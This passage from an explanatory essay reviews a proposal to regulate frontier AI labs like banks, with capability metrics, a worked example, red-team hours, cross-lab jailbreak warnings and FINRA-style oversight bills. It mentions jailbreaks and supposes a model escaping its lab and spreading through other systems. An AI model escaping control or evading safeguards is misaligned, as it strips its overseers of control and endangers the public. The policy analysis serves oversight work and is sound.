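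Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a very capable model in a sealed environment would score almost zero, even though connecting it to other systems could take only an afternoon. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum reach for highly capable models and has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

"Cumulative red-team hours" measure how long experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for more if the tester is independent of the lab and has deeper access to the model. The "alignment robustness score", from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules when people try to trick it or when it works on long tasks.

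A model with a high ECAR, too little testing or a low robustness score needs larger "buffers". Mehta borrows this term from banking and uses it for practical restrictions and checks, such as limits on the model's tools, isolation from networks, and extra audits.

### A worked example

Mehta illustrates the metrics with Model X, an imaginary research agent that about 400 people use inside a large lab. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The agent has many tools and works on long tasks, but it can't release software by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Its reach is 0.15, more than the number of users would suggest, because it writes code that other systems later use. The result is

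3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25.

The strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so Model X seems to fall below it. But the lab has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use, and the evaluators can say only that autonomy lies between 0.55 and 0.85 and reach between 0.10 and 0.25. To make secrecy costly, Mehta uses the top of each range:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25.

This puts Model X in the strictest tier. In this example, uncertainty about reach matters more than the incomplete disclosure about tools, which Mehta blames. If the lab disclosed every tool and the evaluators settled on an autonomy of 0.70, the score would still be 5.25 × 10^25. If they instead settled on a reach of 0.15, the score would drop to 3.8 × 10^25, and the model would no longer be in the strictest tier.

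The testing record looks like this:

| Testers | Hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The minimum for the strictest tier is 1,000, so the lab is 412 short. The government institute could make up the difference in 1,030 hours with its present access, or in 412 hours with full access. A lab therefore benefits under the formula from opening its model to independent testers. But the lab's own team could also make up the difference with 1,373 more hours, about a month's work for nine people, which a large lab could easily spare. Mehta would discount hours spent testing the same weaknesses again, which would help.

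Model X also has a robustness score of 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. The lab therefore has to block most of the model's outgoing network connections and stop it from writing code for other systems until an independent audit. The lab can't give the model more users or tools, and has to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the model's tier.

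All the thresholds are illustrative. The paper contains no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that 1,000 hours is enough testing or that a model with twice the ECAR is twice as dangerous.

### Important labs and sudden progress

Since the metrics apply to one model at a time, a lab could replace an agent that scores 6 × 10^25 with three that score 2 × 10^25 each. None would reach the strictest tier, although the total would be the same. To address this, Mehta proposes designating some labs as "systemically important AI institutions", with requirements that depend on the lab as a whole. A lab would qualify if its capabilities, its computing power or other businesses' dependence on it made its failure dangerous to the wider AI industry. Major suppliers of computing power could qualify too. Mehta gives no formula for applying these criteria, so it is hard to tell how many companies would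 qualify.

The proposal also has a version of the countercyclical capital buffer. A "capability surge index" tracks how fast the total ECAR of the designated labs has risen over recent weeks or quarters, and also takes account of dangerous-capability tests and scores on standard tasks for AI agents. When the index rises quickly, the coordinator must publicly explain whether it will tighten the requirements, but it keeps the final decision. If a model crosses a danger threshold that the coordinator announced in advance, controls can tighten immediately.

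The main part of the index could fall as models become more autonomous. Suppose two labs each have a model with training computation of 10^26, a reach of 0.5 and an autonomy of 1. Their total ECAR is 10^26. One lab then makes its model twice as autonomous. That model still scores 1, because autonomy is scored relative to the most autonomous model, but the other lab's model drops to 0.5 and the total falls to 7.5 × 10^25. If both models became twice as autonomous, the total wouldn't change. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and the other evidence in the index would probably reveal the increase. A fixed reference value, like those in the US surcharge formula for large banks, would still be safer.

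Relaxing the controls is harder to justify than releasing a bank's buffer. Releasing a buffer helps a bank keep lending, but models already in use remain just as dangerous when AI progress slows. Mehta's argument is partly political, since rules that loosen in calm periods may be more likely to survive a change of government.

### Comparing signals across labs

Adding up ECAR scores has the same weakness as pooling risk registers in the earlier example of ten firms. The total doesn't show whether the models would fail together. To assess that, the coordinator would look at what labs share, including model designs, training data, cloud providers, testing methods, outside tools and staff who move between labs.

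A warning would go out if, for example, the same type of jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) worked at two or more labs within a set period, or if several labs crossed the same kind of danger threshold at about the same time. Each lab would know only about its own result.

Some of these warnings would be coincidences. If a new jailbreak has an independent 10% chance of working at each of five labs, it will work at two or more of them about 8% of the time. Researchers who try 20 such jailbreaks should expect one or two of these matches even if the labs have nothing in common. The coordinator would need to compare the number of matches with the number expected by chance, as Bommasani and colleagues did for repeated job rejections. A jailbreak that works at two labs needs fixing whatever the cause, but only matches in excess of that baseline suggest a shared one.

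Mehta acknowledges that these measurements don't exist yet. Banks had reported to regulators for decades before anyone could measure the connections between them reliably.

### What AI lacks that banking has

Mehta maps six parts of the Basel rules onto AI. For most of them, something that the original depends on is missing or incomplete:

| Bank tool | Mehta's version | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
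| Capital based on risk | Restrictions based on the three metrics | Money set aside to absorb losses |
| Surcharges for important banks | Stricter rules for important labs | Agreed indicators and comparable data |
| Countercyclical buffer | Controls that tighten when progress speeds up | Long records of earlier cycles |
| Public disclosure | Labs publish computing use, test results and incidents | Investors who bear most of the harm |
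| Resolution plans | Plans to shut down or retire a model | A power to take over a failing lab |
| Expert central banks | A government unit of AI specialists | Less, since the UK, US and EU have such units |

An auditor can check that a bank with assets of 100 and debts of 96 has equity of 4. No similar formula connects a lab's computing power to the safety of its models, so a false robustness score would be harder to detect than a false equity figure.

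Labs would have a reason to report low scores, as banks did with their risk models. Mehta proposes that evaluators assign autonomy and reach from standard tables and publish the result beside the lab's own figure. If the lab in the example claimed an autonomy of 0.4 and the table gave 0.7, its ECAR would be 1.8 × 10^25 using its own value and 3.15 × 10^25 using the table's. Auditors could then ask about the difference. This is a good idea, though someone would have to write tables that still work for new kinds of agents.

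Supervisors can treat a sharp fall in the price of a bank's shares or bonds as a warning of trouble. Mehta sees no similar market signal for a lab's risk. More disclosure could help provide one. According to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026), a US stock exchange has proposed standards that would require yearly independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI safeguards. But a share price mainly reflects what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If criminals used a lab's model to attack hospitals, the lab's share price would fall by the losses investors expected for the lab, which could be far less than the harm to patients.

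AI also changes faster than credit. A lab that got a year's notice, as banks usually do, might replace the model before the rule took effect. Mehta therefore wants the coordinator to act within weeks or quarters, which leaves little time to decide whether a surge is real.

The most serious difference is that AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort. If a model escaped its lab and spread through other computer systems, no authority would have a remedy comparable to a central bank's emergency loans. Mehta concludes that prevention has to be stronger for AI. That makes errors in the metrics more serious, because the metrics would determine how much prevention each model gets.

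### The danger of false assurance

Mehta anticipates the objection that the system might only look rigorous, because its metrics are estimates built on other estimates, events may move too fast for supervisors, and the US agencies that would run it currently have little interest in enforcement. Ratios and tiers could then reassure people without making anything safer. Hacker and colleagues report that other scholars have similarly criticized the EU's AI Act, calling its systemic-risk duties "risk theatre".

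Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of the Basel rules, not their form. The metrics are a starting point, and a pilot could show they are wrong. The pilot would consist of exercises in which one team simulates a threat, such as an employee stealing a model, and another responds. Organizers would measure how quickly people assessed and fixed the threat.

This answer is convincing for the reporting half of the proposal, which such exercises could test well. They would reveal much less about whether the scores predict harm. To find that out, researchers would need to compare earlier scores with a long record of real incidents. The reporting system might eventually supply that record, so it would make sense to start with the reports and attach binding restrictions to the scores later.

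### The harms it would reach

The proposal is about dangerous capabilities inside labs, but it also targets a fully structural harm, the race among labs to shorten safety tests. If every lab shortens its tests because it expects its rivals to do the same, no lab can stop the race by slowing down alone. Requirements that tighten for all the leading labs at once could stop it, much as a charge on every firm would in the earlier example of 100 firms and a profitable tool.

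The proposal would not cover hiring software or rent-setting programs because they aren't leading labs' internal systems. If it later covered released models, a model's reach score and safety requirements would rise as more banks used it. But labs would report dangerous capabilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden flaws in a model's aims. An unintended model error that led 50 banks to make the same bad loans would not clearly fit any of these categories, and job loss would fit them even less.

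Hacker and colleagues distinguish failures of one widely used model, similar failures in several models, harms from AI built into large online platforms, and harms from AI built into institutions such as courts, police forces and banks. Mehta's comparison across labs deals mainly with similar failures in several models. Hacker and colleagues instead want to broaden the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which is limited to the most advanced models and to significant effects on the EU market. Lawmakers could still apply the strictest duties only to some developers, for example to spare small companies, without implying that other models can't cause systemic harm.

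### A referee that the industry pays for

The leading US proposals in mid-2026 also borrowed from finance, but from the oversight of stockbrokers rather than banks. Stockbrokers are overseen by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry pays for and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. On July 14, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for the most capable AI models. It would test them before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

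Days later, the Trump administration was considering a regulator of this kind, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had also published plans. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single US-led body that could restrict dangerous models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted the most government control, with a federal agency, like the one for aviation, that could block a release (Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*).

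Under these plans, overseers would mainly examine one model at a time, so the plans are closer to microprudential regulation. A body that tested every leading model could compare the results, but somebody would have to give it that task. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would submit models up to 30 days before release. Testers could look for dangerous abilities in that time, but they couldn't yet know how many banks or employers would come to depend on the model.

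*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers the FINRA model reasonable but lists several unsolved problems. Its three authors include Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser. They note that a single certificate reveals little about a system that keeps changing, and that scientists haven't agreed on how to measure the most capable models. They also expect the public to distrust a body that studies what companies and security agencies fear but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

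### Power to demand data and block models

Three bills before the US Congress share a basic structure, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026). A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have advanced models evaluated, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any advanced model is released. Separately, the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

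A regulator like this would have the legal power that Mehta's voluntary pilot lacks, but it couldn't tell who depends on a model just by examining it. To find shared dependence, it would also need lists of important customers and what they use the model for, similar to the registers EU financial firms keep under DORA. Blocking a model would also be a poor remedy if half a country's banks already relied on it.

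Reporting across firms is a smaller step. A House bill from June 2026 would require leading developers to report dangerous capabilities in their models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. This would be quick and fairly cheap. If five labs each have one near miss in a year, each may attribute it to bad luck, but an official who reads all five reports might notice a common cause.

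Sharing reports wouldn't reduce the number of firms exposed to that cause. Nagaraj and Lee, whose model of AI agents in finance was described earlier, add that attackers make monitoring even less useful because they can choose the time and target, whereas a bad update happens at a random time. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to help both attackers and defenders, with attackers keeping the advantage in the worst cases. This strengthens their case for limiting dependence on any one model.

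### Limits on sharing a model

Bank regulators limit how much a bank can lend to a single borrower. A similar rule for AI might forbid a bank from running more than a quarter of its services on one model. Suppose 20 banks obey this rule by dividing their services among the same four models. Each bank would be better diversified, but all 20 could still use the same model for payments. If that model failed, payments would stop at every bank, and customers could not make them by switching to another.

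A limit on any one model's share would therefore have to apply to a service across the whole country. For example, regulators could bar any model from handling more than 30% of payments. They would then have to decide which banks must switch when a model becomes too popular, and some banks would end up with a worse product. Regulators could choose by auctioning the right to use the popular model. A limit seems justified for payments, where a simultaneous failure does enormous damage, but it would be hard to defend for software that drafts emails.

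### Competing private regulators

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. The government would set target results, such as a maximum rate of serious incidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI developer would hire one of these regulators, and the government would audit the regulators' work.

Competition among regulators could attract experts whom governments struggle to hire and encourage better testing methods. It could also reward leniency, since the regulators' customers are the companies they regulate. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluators to credit rating agencies before 2008. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous. Government audits could prevent such leniency if bad regulators really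 lost their licences.

A private regulator would normally see only its own clients. If three regulators each supervised two labs, none could tell whether all six had the same weakness. Mehta suggests that private regulators send reports in a common format to a public coordinator. This would combine the two designs, but the government would need much of the expertise it had hoped to buy.

### Capture, abuse and large firms

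A regulator that depends on a few powerful companies may start to serve them. Mehta's remedies include a waiting period before officials can join a lab, public records of private meetings, and enough government experts to check what labs claim. FINRA has more public members than industry members on its board, but the Council on Foreign Relations article warns that public members can develop conflicts of interest too. The article proposes that no industry money fund decisions about what "safe" means and that labs pay only for shared testing equipment.

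The government might also abuse the system. It could use safety reports to spy on labs, demand secret access to their models or punish companies it disliked. Mehta points out that US AI policy recently changed direction when the government changed. The proposal would therefore restrict by law what officials may do with the reports, let labs challenge decisions in court, and require legislators to renew the system regularly. It would also keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), user data and sensitive business information out of the reports.

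Keeping business information out would exclude a lab's customer list, which is sensitive but also the best evidence of shared dependence. A compromise would be to collect names only for critical services such as payments and hospitals. Regular renewal also has a drawback, because financial crises are often decades apart and a system that works well may look unnecessary when it comes up for renewal.

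Giving such powers to a private body raises legal doubts. In a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier examines whether the US Constitution would allow it. He also argues that existing government systems are badly suited to detecting the risks or judging labs' safeguards.

Regulation can also protect large firms from competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2% of revenue at a lab that earns $10 billion but 40% at one that earns $50 million. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, accepts that self-regulation could be part of the answer but warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Mehta would put the heaviest duties on designated labs and offer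 smaller ones grants, free compliance software and supervised trials. These measures should help, but a small lab would still face a jump in costs as it approached the size for designation. If it sold itself to a larger lab instead, customers would depend on fewer suppliers.

### Resilience outside the labs

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for putting more effort into preparing the rest of society. They expect AI to transform the economy, but think the speed will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly models improve. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

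Kapoor and colleagues criticize both people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are and people who think only about the power of AI. Their example is medicine, where AI may discover drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. They want to ask how regulators could speed up testing, instead of treating slow trials as irrelevant or permanent. They support a range of defences against AI's risks and consider resilience the most neglected. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so controls at a few labs can't be the only protection.

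Resilience has a practical advantage for harms from many actors, because it can work even when nobody has identified the cause. In the earlier medical clinic example, ten groups using a faulty model sent 200 extra patients a day to emergency departments that had room for 50. If the city could call in enough staff for 200, the patients would get care whichever company's software had failed. Unemployment insurance also helps people whether they lost their jobs to AI or to a recession.

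Resilience works less well when the harm is gradual or impossible to undo. Spare hospital capacity does nothing for an applicant whom every employer rejects, or for a tenant who pays too much rent. Better vaccines would reduce the damage from a biological attack, but preventing the attack would be much better. New defences may also take a long time to build if organizations adapt as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues think. Slow adoption of AI would give organizations some of that time, except where a single capable model can do great harm before most of them have adopted AI.

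Somebody also has to pay for resilience. Suppose a manual backup for payments costs a bank $2 million a year and reduces its own expected losses by $1 million, but saves its customers $5 million. The backup is worth having, but a bank that counts only its own losses won't build it, so a regulator would have to require it or help pay for it.
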